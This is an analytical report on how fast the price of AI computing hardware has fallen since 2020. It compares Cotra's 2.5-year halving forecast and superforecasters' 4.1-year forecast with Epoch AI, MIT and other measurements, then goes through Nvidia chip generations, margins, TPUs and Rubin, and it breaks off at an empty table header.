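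For one question, participants had to forecast the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of one GFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s) on a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar converted the answers into FLOP per dollar for use in Cotra's model. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a 90% range from 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price of computation halves every 4.1 years, with a range from 2.6 to 7.5.

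The next table extends each forecast at its own steady rate.

| FLOP per dollar | Halving time | 2025 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2.5 years | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Cotra, corrected in 2022 | 2.5 years | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 3.9 × 10²¹ |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 4.1 years | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ |

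For 2025, the superforecasters were about twice as optimistic as Cotra's original report but more pessimistic than her corrected figure, which is almost five times theirs. By 2050, the gap between their forecast and her corrected one grows to a factor of 68, mostly because the halving times differ.

The starting point was low largely because forecasters used old data. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article cited in the question, and so predicted prices for 2024 that were worse than those already available in 2022. The article was probably the one with a table of the cost of a GFLOPS over time. The last entry in the AI Impacts wiki's copy of that table is from October 2017. Another team complained of a shallow pool of forecasters, few arguments and "erroneous inputs". According to Hadshar, the best estimate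 of FLOP per dollar by 2023 was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range, and Cotra's corrected figure for 2025 was also too low, though closer.

Hadshar calculated the halving time from the starting price and the 2050 forecast, so an error in the starting price also affects the halving time. If the superforecasters had started from a price one-sixth as high but kept their 2050 forecast, the implied halving time would have been about seven years. If they had lowered both figures by the same factor, it would have stayed at 4.1 years. Nobody can tell which they would have done, so the 4.1-year figure deserves less weight than a direct forecast of the rate would.

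The two forecasts should have differed even with perfect data, because they predict different quantities. The tournament's question was about a chip's retail price at release, whereas Cotra's corrected figure includes the discount that large companies get. Hadshar thinks this discount explains most of the gap in the starting figures. A discount of a factor of two to three would reduce the gap from a factor of almost five to between 1.5 and 2.3. The halving times differ partly because Cotra included gains specific to AI, such as cheaper communication and 8-bit numbers, which were irrelevant to the tournament's question.

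Over the longer run, the teams disagreed mostly about new technology. Some thought optical or quantum computing might make prices drop suddenly, and one mentioned a possible return to the older, faster trend. Others expected progress to slow further as chips approached physical limits, or feared that a war over Taiwan would raise prices. One team suggested that arithmetic speed might stop rising while designers focused on memory. Several of these arguments came from Cotra's report, which at least one team cited, so the tournament was not an entirely independent check on her reasoning.

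The experts' forecasts tended to be closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, by around an order of magnitude across the inputs that Hadshar compared. But most of these experts worked in fields other than AI. Only five or six AI specialists answered the relevant questions, too few to analyse separately.

Hadshar also ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' medians for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. This lowered the probability that someone could afford to train a transformative model by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. The slower fall in hardware prices accounted for much of this drop, but slower growth in spending accounted for more.

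## How fast has the price of computing performance fallen since 2020?

The purchase price of a given amount of computing performance has halved about every two to two and a half years since 2020. Cotra's forecast of a 2.5-year halving time was about right or slightly pessimistic, and the superforecasters' forecast of 4.1 years has been too long so far. The shortest serious estimate is 1.7 years, but it covers only chips sold from 2023 to 2025. Most of the disagreement between studies comes from how they count operations and whose prices they use.

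### The evidence available in 2022

In 2022 Epoch AI merged two datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each chip's peak 32-bit speed by its listed price and fitted an exponential trend to the results. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

The doubling time was different for smaller groups of chips. It was 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13) for the 26 chips that machine-learning researchers commonly used, 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52) for the 57 that had the best price-performance in some month, and 2.3 years (1.7 to 3.6) for the 91 with known 16-bit speeds. Epoch AI gave little weight to the shorter doubling time for machine-learning chips, because laboratories might simply have begun to buy better chips. It concluded that 2.5 years described the previous 15 years well, and that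 a doubling time below two or above three years was implausible.

Cotra had reached the same number only by giving weight to the faster trend of earlier decades. Epoch AI got it from the recent period alone, although a single trend line fitted to 15 years of data can hide a slow stretch. Epoch AI also listed the Median Group's estimate as a doubling every 1.5 years, whereas Barnett had quoted 3.5 years. It mentioned errors in the group's work, which the group later corrected, so the Median Group's figure is weak evidence for a slowdown.

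The follow-up, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), focused on chips that researchers had used in notable machine-learning experiments. For 33 of them, released between 2010 and 2023, 32-bit computation per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90% range from 1.6 to 2.9. The doubling time for general-purpose GPUs was again 2.5 years. Epoch AI adjusted release prices for inflation and spread them over two years of use. Customers could only rent some chips, such as Google's TPUs, so these had no release price. For those, Epoch AI started from Google Cloud's hourly price in July 2023 and assumed that 40% of it was profit.

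### Newer measurements

These studies treated each chip model as one data point, however many chips were sold. In 2026 Epoch AI instead measured average performance per dollar spent. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, it added up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divided the total by what buyers had paid. If buyers spent $9 billion on chips that deliver one unit of performance per dollar and $1 billion on chips that deliver four, the average would be 1.3 units per dollar.

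The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Performance is peak speed multiplied by the number of bits, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Average performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second over the period. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means the price of a given level of performance halved every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3).

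Twelve quarters is a short period from which to estimate a trend. The average rose by a factor of 2.5 in the 2.75 years between the first quarter and the last, and those endpoints alone imply a doubling every 2.1 years. The fitted line is steeper because most of the gain came in a burst from late 2024, and a single growth rate is a poor description of such uneven growth.

The series also leaves out the first three years of the decade. A rough way to fill the gap is to start from the A100, which Epoch AI prices at about what buyers paid when it began shipping in volume in 2020. Adjusted for inflation, the average dollar spent at the end of 2025 bought about 4.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an A100 in 2020, a doubling every 2.6 years. Many customers in 2020 were still buying older chips that gave worse value, so the performance per dollar of the average purchase probably rose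 somewhat faster.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT (2026), covers 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Peak speed at 16 bits doubled every 1.43 years, but launch prices rose by 14.8% a year, so speed per dollar grew more slowly. It rose by 40.8% a year at 16 bits and 31.3% at 32 bits, which means the price of a given speed halved every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively. For programs that can use the chips' ability to skip zeros (sparsity), speed per dollar grew by 49.7% and 39.6% a year.

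The price data are the weak part of that study. Nvidia rarely announces an official price for its best chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals. The study has launch prices for only 68 of the 102 models, so its per-dollar trends exclude the other 34.

Two other estimates from Epoch AI are close to Cotra's figure. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave a rate equivalent to a doubling every 2.6 years. *What you need to know about AI chips*, which Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the doubling time across chip generations at roughly 2.5 years since the early 2010s and says the Blackwell generation continues the pattern. Epoch AI thus publishes both 1.7 and 2.5 years as current figures, based on different periods and different methods.

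### Which operations count

The older trends used 32-bit speed because makers had published it for almost every chip, but by 2023 it had become a poor guide to the cost of AI. Nvidia had added "tensor cores", circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and work fastest on numbers stored in fewer bits. In Epoch AI's data, moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores made the same chip about eight times faster on average. A 32-bit trend leaves out this gain, which equals about seven years of progress at the historical pace.

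The ranking of chips also depends on numerical precision. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the most 32-bit computation per dollar in the 2023 data, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as much 4-bit computation per dollar as the AMD card.

Epoch AI excludes tensor cores from its basic 16-bit trend, in which speed grows by 36% a year, and treats them as an additional improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT always use the fastest circuits on a chip, which is one reason their 16-bit speed grows by 62% a year. They argue that ordinary circuits and tensor cores share limited space on a chip, so a designer can fit more of one by including less of the other. A trend that covers only ordinary circuits would then show a slowdown when designers had just shifted transistors to tensor cores.

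That is a good argument for including tensor cores when measuring past progress, but a weaker one for projecting the result forwards, because part of the gain was a single jump. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit support (introduced in 2016) and tensor cores (2017) together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Spread over 18 years, a tenfold gain adds nearly 14% a year. Without it, their annual rate of 40.8% would be about 24%, and the halving time would be 3.2 years instead of 2.0.

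The MIT study's 32-bit result, a 31.3% annual rise in price-performance, is close to that of a study by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, although the MIT study contrasts the two. Baily and colleagues combined gaming, workstation and data-centre GPUs, left out tensor cores, and found that the price of a unit of computing speed fell by about 24% a year. That is equivalent to price-performance rising by about 32% a year, since 1 ÷ 0.76 is 1.32.

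Comparing chips at different precisions can considerably change the apparent rate of price decline. According to Epoch AI, the H100 of 2022 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which is a doubling every 1.5 years. That factor matches a comparison of the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed. When both chips are compared at 16 bits, the factor is about 9 and the doubling time is 1.9 years.

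"Huang's law" relies on the same kind of comparison. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, first described a 25-fold improvement in GPUs every five years, and in 2024 he presented a thousandfold gain over eight years. The later figure compares the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second with the B200's 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, including sparsity. That is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

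Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this version relies on five chips or designs and mixes precisions. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four, and skipping zeros accounts for another factor of two. Removing both leaves a factor of about 130 and a doubling time of 1.1 years. They also consider it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter. Two more halvings would reduce 4 bits to one. Huang's law describes speed, not price, so even a corrected version would not be comparable with the forecasts.

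Epoch AI's 2026 analysis multiplied operations by bits to prevent this problem. That works as long as a chip runs exactly twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. Nvidia's GB300, which accounted for just over half of the tracked spending at the end of 2025, speeds up by more than that. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the closely related B300 at 4,500 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion, about three times as many, with 4-bit numbers.

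Epoch AI credits the GB300 with roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, which matches the GB300's speed with 4-bit numbers. This figure applies only to developers who can use 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, average price-performance would grow about 40% a year instead of 49%, and the price of a given amount of performance would halve in about 2.1 years instead of 1.7.

In another respect, Epoch AI's bit-adjusted measure is too strict a test of Cotra's forecast, because the forecast included a twofold saving from 8-bit numbers and the measure excludes it. Including the full factor of two in the rough comparison with the A100 shortens the halving time since 2020 from 2.6 years to 1.7. The full saving may not have arrived by 2025, though, since Epoch AI found that in past cycles new number formats took three to four years to come into widespread use.

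### Whose price, and for which chips

The price in these studies can mean an announced price, an estimate of what customers paid, or what a company spent to have its own chips made. Del Sozzo and colleagues used launch prices. Epoch AI estimated what buyers paid for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders. It lowered its estimate for the H100 from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 but kept a single price for most other chips, so it misses any later discounts on them.

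Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. Epoch AI values these chips at what each company pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, about 2.6 times the average purchase at the end of 2025. Some of that advantage arises because the TPU's price doesn't include Nvidia's margin, and an outside customer would probably have paid more.

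This inflates the average level of price-performance but has little effect on its growth. A trend fitted only to the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately shows growth of about 48% a year, almost the same as for all 24 chips. The effect could become larger because Google has begun to sell TPUs to outside customers, including Anthropic, and Epoch AI plans to adjust its chip costs for what those customers pay. Measured price-performance could then fall without any change in the chips.

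The estimated rate also depends on whether it covers all chips or only the best ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues repeated their analysis on the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year, 18 in total. Speed grew faster in this group than across the whole range, but launch prices grew much faster, at 22.7% a year compared with 14.8%. Speed per dollar therefore rose two to three percentage points a year more slowly, and the price of a given speed halved about every 2.2 years at 16 bits and 2.8 years at 32 bits. Developers of the largest models tend to buy these chips, so the slower figures may describe their costs better.

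An average over purchases avoids having to choose particular chips, but it changes when buyers switch chips for any reason. In late 2024, about a tenth of the spending in Epoch AI's data went on the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. It delivered less than a fifth as much performance per dollar as the GB200, a Blackwell chip on sale at the same time. By the end of 2025, H20 sales had disappeared from the data, which raised the average performance per dollar without any technical progress.

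Chips also need servers, networks and buildings. For its 2024 estimate, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. This is closer to what a data centre operator pays, and it may be one reason the estimated rate was only 30% a year.

Data on whole supercomputers provide another check. According to Epoch AI, the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also reports that hardware cost has grown by a factor of 1.9 a year. These rates imply that performance per dollar doubles about every 2.4 years. This estimate is sensitive to rounding, since a performance doubling time of 8.5 or 9.5 months would change it to 2.0 or 2.9 years.

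Inflation accounts for a smaller part of the disagreement. Without an inflation adjustment, Epoch AI's growth rate for 2023 to 2025 would be 45% instead of 49%. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust their prices for inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 2.5% a year over the period they studied, so in constant dollars their 16-bit rate would be about 44%, and the halving time would be 1.9 years instead of 2.0. Cotra's model uses constant dollars, so the adjusted rates are the fairer comparison.

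Researchers don't agree on the right price index. Epoch AI used producer prices in the data industry for its 2024 estimate and consumer prices for its 2026 analysis. Our World in Data also chose consumer prices, after some internal debate, because no index covers AI-specific goods. It reasoned that consumer prices at least show what else the money could have bought.

### Memory

All these measurements use peak arithmetic speed, and memory has improved much more slowly. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory capacity per dollar grew by 9.0% a year and memory bandwidth per dollar, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory for a given price, grew by 7.8%. At those rates, the price of memory capacity halves every eight years and the price of bandwidth every nine. Performance per dollar therefore improves more slowly for a training run limited by memory than these measurements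 indicate.

The recent record looks better for running finished models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate uses an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. These figures are totals rather than amounts per dollar, and they concern running models, whereas Cotra's forecast was about training them. Still, they suggest that memory has held back the newest systems less than the long-run trend would imply.

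### The measurements against the forecasts

Epoch AI's 2026 analysis uses the prices and chips closest to those in Cotra's forecast, but it covers less than three years. The longer series give more reliable trends, but for hardware less relevant to her question. The evidence therefore favours a halving time of 2.5 years or somewhat less over a confident claim that progress has sped up.

The superforecasters were predicting retail prices, so the closest comparison is Epoch AI's 2022 trend for the chips with the best price-performance in each month. Its halving time of 2.95 years is longer than most of the others but still well below the superforecasters' 4.1 years. Their figure is also an average for 2024 to 2050, so a few fast years cannot refute it. If prices halve every 2.5 years until 2030 and about every five years after that, the forecast for 2050 will still be correct. But as a measure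 of the trend so far, 4.1 years is outside every interval that Epoch AI published.

In the table, "held" means a halving time within 10% of Cotra's 2.5 years (2.25 to 2.75 years). Bracketed ranges are 95% intervals for the 2022 study and 90% intervals elsewhere.

| Measurement | Period | What it counts | Price | Halving time in years | Cotra's 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cotra's forecast* | From 2020 | Computation for AI training | Price to developers | 2.5 | – |
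| *Superforecasters' forecast* | 2024–2050 | Speed of a widely used processor | Lowest retail price | 4.1 (2.6–7.5) | – |
| Epoch AI 2022, 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | Listed | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | Held |
| The same, 91 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 16-bit | Listed | 2.3 (1.7–3.6) | Held |
| The same, 26 machine-learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | Listed | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | Faster, but range includes 2.5 |
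| The same, 57 best-value GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | Listed | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | Slower |
| Epoch AI 2023, 33 machine-learning chips | 2010–2023 | 32-bit | Release or adjusted rental, real | 2.1 (1.6–2.9) | Faster, but range includes 2.5 |
| Rahman, leading data-centre chips | To 2024 | Peak speed | Share of server price, real | 2.6 | Held |
| Baily and colleagues, all GPU classes | To 2025 | 32-bit, no tensor cores | Listed | 2.5 | Held |
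| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 68 Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | 32-bit | Launch, nominal | 2.5 | Held |
| The same | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | Launch, nominal | 2.0 | Faster |
| The same, with sparsity | 2007–2025 | 16-bit; 32-bit | Launch, nominal | 1.7; 2.1 | Faster |
| The same, 18 fastest GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit; 32-bit | Launch, nominal | 2.2; 2.8 | Slightly faster; slightly slower |
| Epoch AI, AI supercomputers | To 2025 | Whole systems | Hardware cost | 2.4 | Held |
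| Epoch AI overview, chip generations | Early 2010s–2026 | Peak speed | Purchase | 2.5 | Held |
| Epoch AI 2026, 24 chips weighted by sales | 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | Paid or production cost, real | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) | Faster |
| The same, with the GB300 counted at 8 bits | 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | Paid or production cost, real | 2.1 | Faster |
| A100 to the average purchase of late 2025 | 2020–2025 | Operations × bits | Paid or production cost, real | 2.6 | Held |

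## Did each new chip generation bring the improvement expected of it?

Not every generation brought the expected improvement. Nvidia's data-centre chips became much faster, but the gain per dollar varied widely from one generation to the next. Cotra forecast that computing prices would halve every 2.5 years, so a chip released 2.5 years after its predecessor should offer twice the speed per dollar. The A100 and the H100 fell short of that pace, and the first Blackwell chips slightly exceeded it. For later chips, the answer depends on whether a developer can use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers.

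| Chip | First shipped | Price paid per chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Shortest numbers usable | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | $18,600 as a share of a server | 125 | 16 bits | 0.9 | 300 |
| A100 | June 2020 | $12,000, or $24,900 as a share of a server | 312 | 16 bits for training, 8 or 4 for running models | 1.6–2.0 | 400 |
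| H100 | October 2022 | $30,000 in 2023, $26,000 in 2025 | 989 | 8 bits | 3.35 | 700 |
| GB200 | Late 2024 | $37,000 | 2,500 | 4 bits | 8 | 1,200 |
| GB300 | Mid-2025 | $42,000 | 2,500 | 4 bits | 8 | 1,400 |
| Rubin | Third quarter of 2026 | $55,000 (estimate) | 4,000 | 4 bits | 19.2 | 2,500, including the data centre's overheads |

All speeds are peak speeds for dense calculations, in which the chip does not skip zeros. The GB200 and GB300 each combine two GPUs with an ordinary processor, but the table gives figures for one GPU.

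The prices are less certain than the speeds. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the A100 at $10,000 to $15,000, the GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000 and the GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000, and the table uses values near the middle of these ranges. The evidence for the H100 is better. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company had sold four million chips of that generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI estimates about $30,000 from its revenue model. For the V100, the table divides the $149,000 launch price of Nvidia's eight-chip server by eight. The A100's server cost $199,000, so the first comparison below uses server prices for both chips.

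| Step | Gain in 16-bit speed | Rise in price | Gain per dollar at 16 bits | Gain per dollar, operations × bits | Gain needed for a 2.5-year halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| A100 to H100, 2023 prices | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| H100 to GB200, 2024 prices | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| GB200 to GB300 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| GB300 to Rubin | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

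The H100 was the biggest disappointment. It was more than three times as fast as the A100 but cost two and a half times as much. Adjusting for inflation since 2020 raises the gain per dollar from 1.3 to about 1.5, still well short of the expected 1.9. The result depends heavily on the price of the A100. At $15,000 the unadjusted gain would be 1.6, and at $10,000 there would be almost no gain. The H100 also had slightly less memory bandwidth per dollar than the A100. Its main advantage was that it could train models with 8-bit numbers at twice its 16-bit speed. Developers who could switch to 8-bit training got about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as on an A100.

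Up to the GB200, both ways of measuring the gain per dollar give the same result, because these chips run exactly twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. The results differ for the GB300, which is no faster than the GB200 at 16 or 8 bits but costs about $5,000 more, so developers who use those formats get about 12% less speed per dollar. For the extra money, they get about 100 gigabytes more memory and 50% more speed at 4 bits.

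Results from tests of real models are equally mixed. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* compares racks of GB300s with the B200, the version of the GB200's chip that Nvidia sells without the extra processor. The GB300 produced 102% more output per dollar than the B200 when each user received 63 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, but at 103 tokens a second the older B200 produced 26% more than the GB300. These figures measure the cost of running a finished model, so they are weak evidence of the price of training one.

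### Why the gains came in bursts

A new chip lowers the average price of computation only once buyers switch to it. Epoch AI scores each chip by operations times bits per inflation-adjusted dollar, with the H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. In early 2023, the A100 scored about 0.63 and the H100 0.80. By late 2025, the GB200 scored 1.76 and the GB300 2.33.

From 2023 to mid-2024, the average score of the chips companies bought rose by only about 6% a year. Buyers moved from the A100 to the H100, which should have raised the average, but they also spent a smaller share of their money on Google's TPUs and other chips that scored higher than either. By the end of 2023, the H100 accounted for 86% of spending, and the average was slightly lower than at the start of the year. In 2024, Chinese purchases of the H20, which scored 0.31, held the average down further.

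The GB200 accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 47% in the first quarter of 2025. By the end of 2025, the two Blackwell chips together made up 79%. The average score rose from 1.03 in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.27 a year later, but only 2% in the following quarter, since most buyers had already switched.

Discounts on existing chips contributed little. The H100's score rose from 0.80 to 1.00 in just under three years, or about 8% a year, and part of that rise came from inflation reducing the real value of a fixed price. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from new models, which were released about two years apart. A forecaster fitting a trend in mid-2024 would have found a halving time of about 12 years, while one looking only at the following year would have found a halving time of less than a year.

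### Where the speed came from

The A100's extra speed came mostly from finer manufacturing. It has 2.6 times as many transistors as the V100 (54 billion versus 21 billion) on a piece of silicon (a die) of almost the same size, and it is 2.5 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. Finer manufacturing can continue to bring gains, but each step costs the manufacturer more.

The H100 has only 1.5 times as many transistors as the A100, so finer manufacturing explains less of its gain. Nvidia doubled the number of 16-bit calculations that each tensor core does per clock cycle, fitted more cores on the chip, and ran them at a higher clock speed. Introducing tensor cores was a one-time gain, but Nvidia can continue to enlarge them. It has made some room by cutting back the circuits for 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for simulations but AI developers rarely need. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data,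 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022, and the B300 has few of those circuits left to remove.

With Blackwell, Nvidia joined two dies to make one chip. Single dies had already reached about 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that the manufacturing equipment can print. The B200 has two dies of that size, made with a refined version of the H100's manufacturing process. It is 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so each die is only about 1.1 times as fast as the H100's single die. For the GB200, the per-die figure is about 1.3.

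Nvidia can repeat this step by joining four dies, but doubling the silicon also raises the cost, so joining dies improves a chip's speed much more than its speed per dollar. Replacing one large die with several small ones can save money, because small dies are less likely to contain a defect. The B200 doesn't get this saving, since each of its dies is as large as the H100's. Joining them may even add to the cost, because a fault in assembly ruins both dies and the attached memory. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of the packages survive assembly.

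Shorter numbers are the remaining source of speed gains, though their length can be halved only a few more times after 4 bits. Nvidia can also change how much of the chip it devotes to each format. The GB300's extra 4-bit speed came from such a change, and so did much of Rubin's 8-bit speed. These gains benefit only developers whose models work with shorter numbers.

Power use rose fourfold from the V100 to the GB200 while 16-bit speed rose twentyfold, so the electricity needed for each operation fell fivefold, about as much as the purchase price per operation.

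### Production costs and margins

Buyers missed out on much of the H100's improvement because Nvidia raised the price far more than its costs can explain. The investment firm Raymond James, quoted by TechRadar, estimated that an H100 costs about $3,320 to make. The H100's price was about $18,000 higher than the A100's, an increase of more than five times that. Demand probably explains most of the increase, since there was a widespread shortage of H100s in 2023.

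Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after paying for production. The H100 cost $3,320 to make and sold for $30,000, a margin of about 89%. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, put the margin above 85%. If Nvidia had kept the price at $12,000, buyers would have gotten the full 3.2-fold gain in speed per dollar, and Nvidia's margin would still have been 72%.

Blackwell's margin was below the earlier 89%. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a chip-level margin of about 80%, and the $30,000 to $40,000 price that Huang named implies 79% to 84%. Production costs therefore rose from about 11% of the price to between 16% and 21%.

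This change in margin accounts for most of Blackwell's gain per dollar. By these estimates, a B200 costs 1.9 times as much to make as an H100 and is 2.3 times as fast, so the production cost per unit of 16-bit speed fell by only about 15%. The price per unit fell by about half, assuming a B200 price of $35,000 and the H100's 2023 price. Nvidia made a chip with twice as much silicon and charged only slightly more for it. It could do so again, but margins can shrink only so far, so forecasters should not project this gain over decades.

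The two cost estimates come from different analysts, although Raymond James also put the B200's cost at over $6,000. Both estimates leave out research, software and networking, which Nvidia must pay for from its margin. Epoch AI adds that Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger assemblies, probably at lower margins than on the chips alone.

Nvidia applies the same markup to extra memory. Epoch AI estimates that the additional memory in a GB300 costs Nvidia about $1,500, and that at a 75% margin the buyer would pay about $6,000 for it.

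### Google's and Amazon's chips

On Epoch AI's scale, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.88 at the end of 2025 and Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.38, compared with 2.33 for Nvidia's best, the GB300. Much of this apparent, roughly twofold difference in value comes from the prices used, which for the two specialised chips are what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers.

Google designs the TPU with the chip company Broadcom, which arranges its manufacture. In Epoch AI's model, a v6e TPU costs Broadcom $1,600 to $1,900 to produce, and Google pays about $4,100 for it. Broadcom's margin on TPUs is around 60%, well below Nvidia's. The price Google pays Broadcom excludes Google's own design work, whereas Nvidia has to recover its research costs from its customers. Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2 and does more of the design work itself through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought.

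Comparing production costs removes most of these differences. Epoch AI puts the v6e's 8-bit speed at 93% of the H100's, which makes it about 1.5 times as fast as a B200 per dollar of production cost. At the prices buyers pay, it is 3.3 times as fast per dollar as the GB200, so more than half of its apparent advantage comes from margins. If Google sold the v6e at an 80% margin, its score would fall from 5.88 to about 2.8, which is still better than the GB300's, though the v6e has much less memory.

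Google's next chip, the TPU v7, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits and costs Google around $12,000. Its score is about 5.0, so on paper the more powerful chip gives Google less speed per dollar than its predecessor.

The v6e and the Trainium2 accounted for only about 5% of tracked spending at the end of 2025, so they had little influence on the average. But TPUs are becoming more important. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. If competition from TPUs forces Nvidia to accept a lower margin, prices could fall a lot without any improvement in the hardware.

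### Rubin

Rubin chips reached customers in the second half of 2026. In August, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* that shipments were beginning and that Rubin would bring in about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. The GB200 also accounted for about 20% of tracked chip spending at the end of 2024, just before the average score jumped. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reported that by December Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks, or 72,000 chips, a month.

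Nvidia lists Rubin's dense speed as 4,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits. That makes it 1.6 times as fast as the GB300 at 16 bits, 3.5 times at 8 bits and 2.3 times at 4 bits. The advertised 50,000 trillion is for calculations that let the chip skip zeros. The analysis *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) gives the range of improvement as 1.6 to 5 times and labels it as Nvidia's claim. The upper figure matches the ratio of the advertised 50,000 trillion to the older GB200's 10,000 trillion.

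Some specifications have changed since the announcement. In January, Tom's Hardware reported a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second, but NVIDIA now lists 19.2, which is still 2.4 times the GB300's.

Tom's Hardware reports that Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge large cloud companies $55,000 per Rubin chip. At that price, Rubin would score about 4.2 on Epoch AI's scale, compared with 2.33 for the GB300.

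Complete racks improve by less. Morgan Stanley puts the price of a 72-chip Rubin rack at $7.8 million and that of a GB300 rack at about $4 million. According to PC Gamer, the $7.8 million is what cloud companies pay, though some headlines described it as the cost of building the rack. At those prices, operations times bits per dollar rise by a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.8, and a dollar buys about 18% less speed at 16 bits than it does with the GB300 rack. Processors and GPUs make up only a little over half the price of the rack, and memory, networking, cooling and other parts make up the rest.

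Tom's Hardware's *Vera Rubin* lists other quotes for the rack of $5 million to $7 million, and a possible price of $8.8 million. The gain over a $4 million GB300 rack would be a factor of 1.9 at $5 million and almost nothing at $8.8 million. Analysts expect racks of Rubin Ultra, the planned successor, to cost $21 million (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*).

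Nvidia itself claims larger gains, saying that Rubin can train a large model with a quarter as many chips as the GB200 and run one at a tenth of the cost per token. The training figure is a projection for one hypothetical model with ten trillion parameters, trained in a month on 100 trillion tokens. If it is right, training would become about 2.7 times cheaper at the estimated chip prices and 1.7 times cheaper at the rack prices. The tenfold saving is also "subject to change", and it applies to running one particular model with fast responses. SemiAnalysis' tests of the GB300 give reason for caution about such ratios, because a modest change in response speed reversed which chip was cheaper.

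### Two expectations from 2020

Cotra thought the A100 might be a sign that the halving time was returning to between 2 and 2.5 years. The A100 itself didn't show this. At the launch prices of the servers, and after inflation, it gave about twice the V100's speed per dollar three years later, a halving time of about three years. Later chips can be compared with an A100 at $12,000 in 2020, again after inflation:

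| Up to | Gain at 16 bits | Halving time | Gain in operations × bits | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
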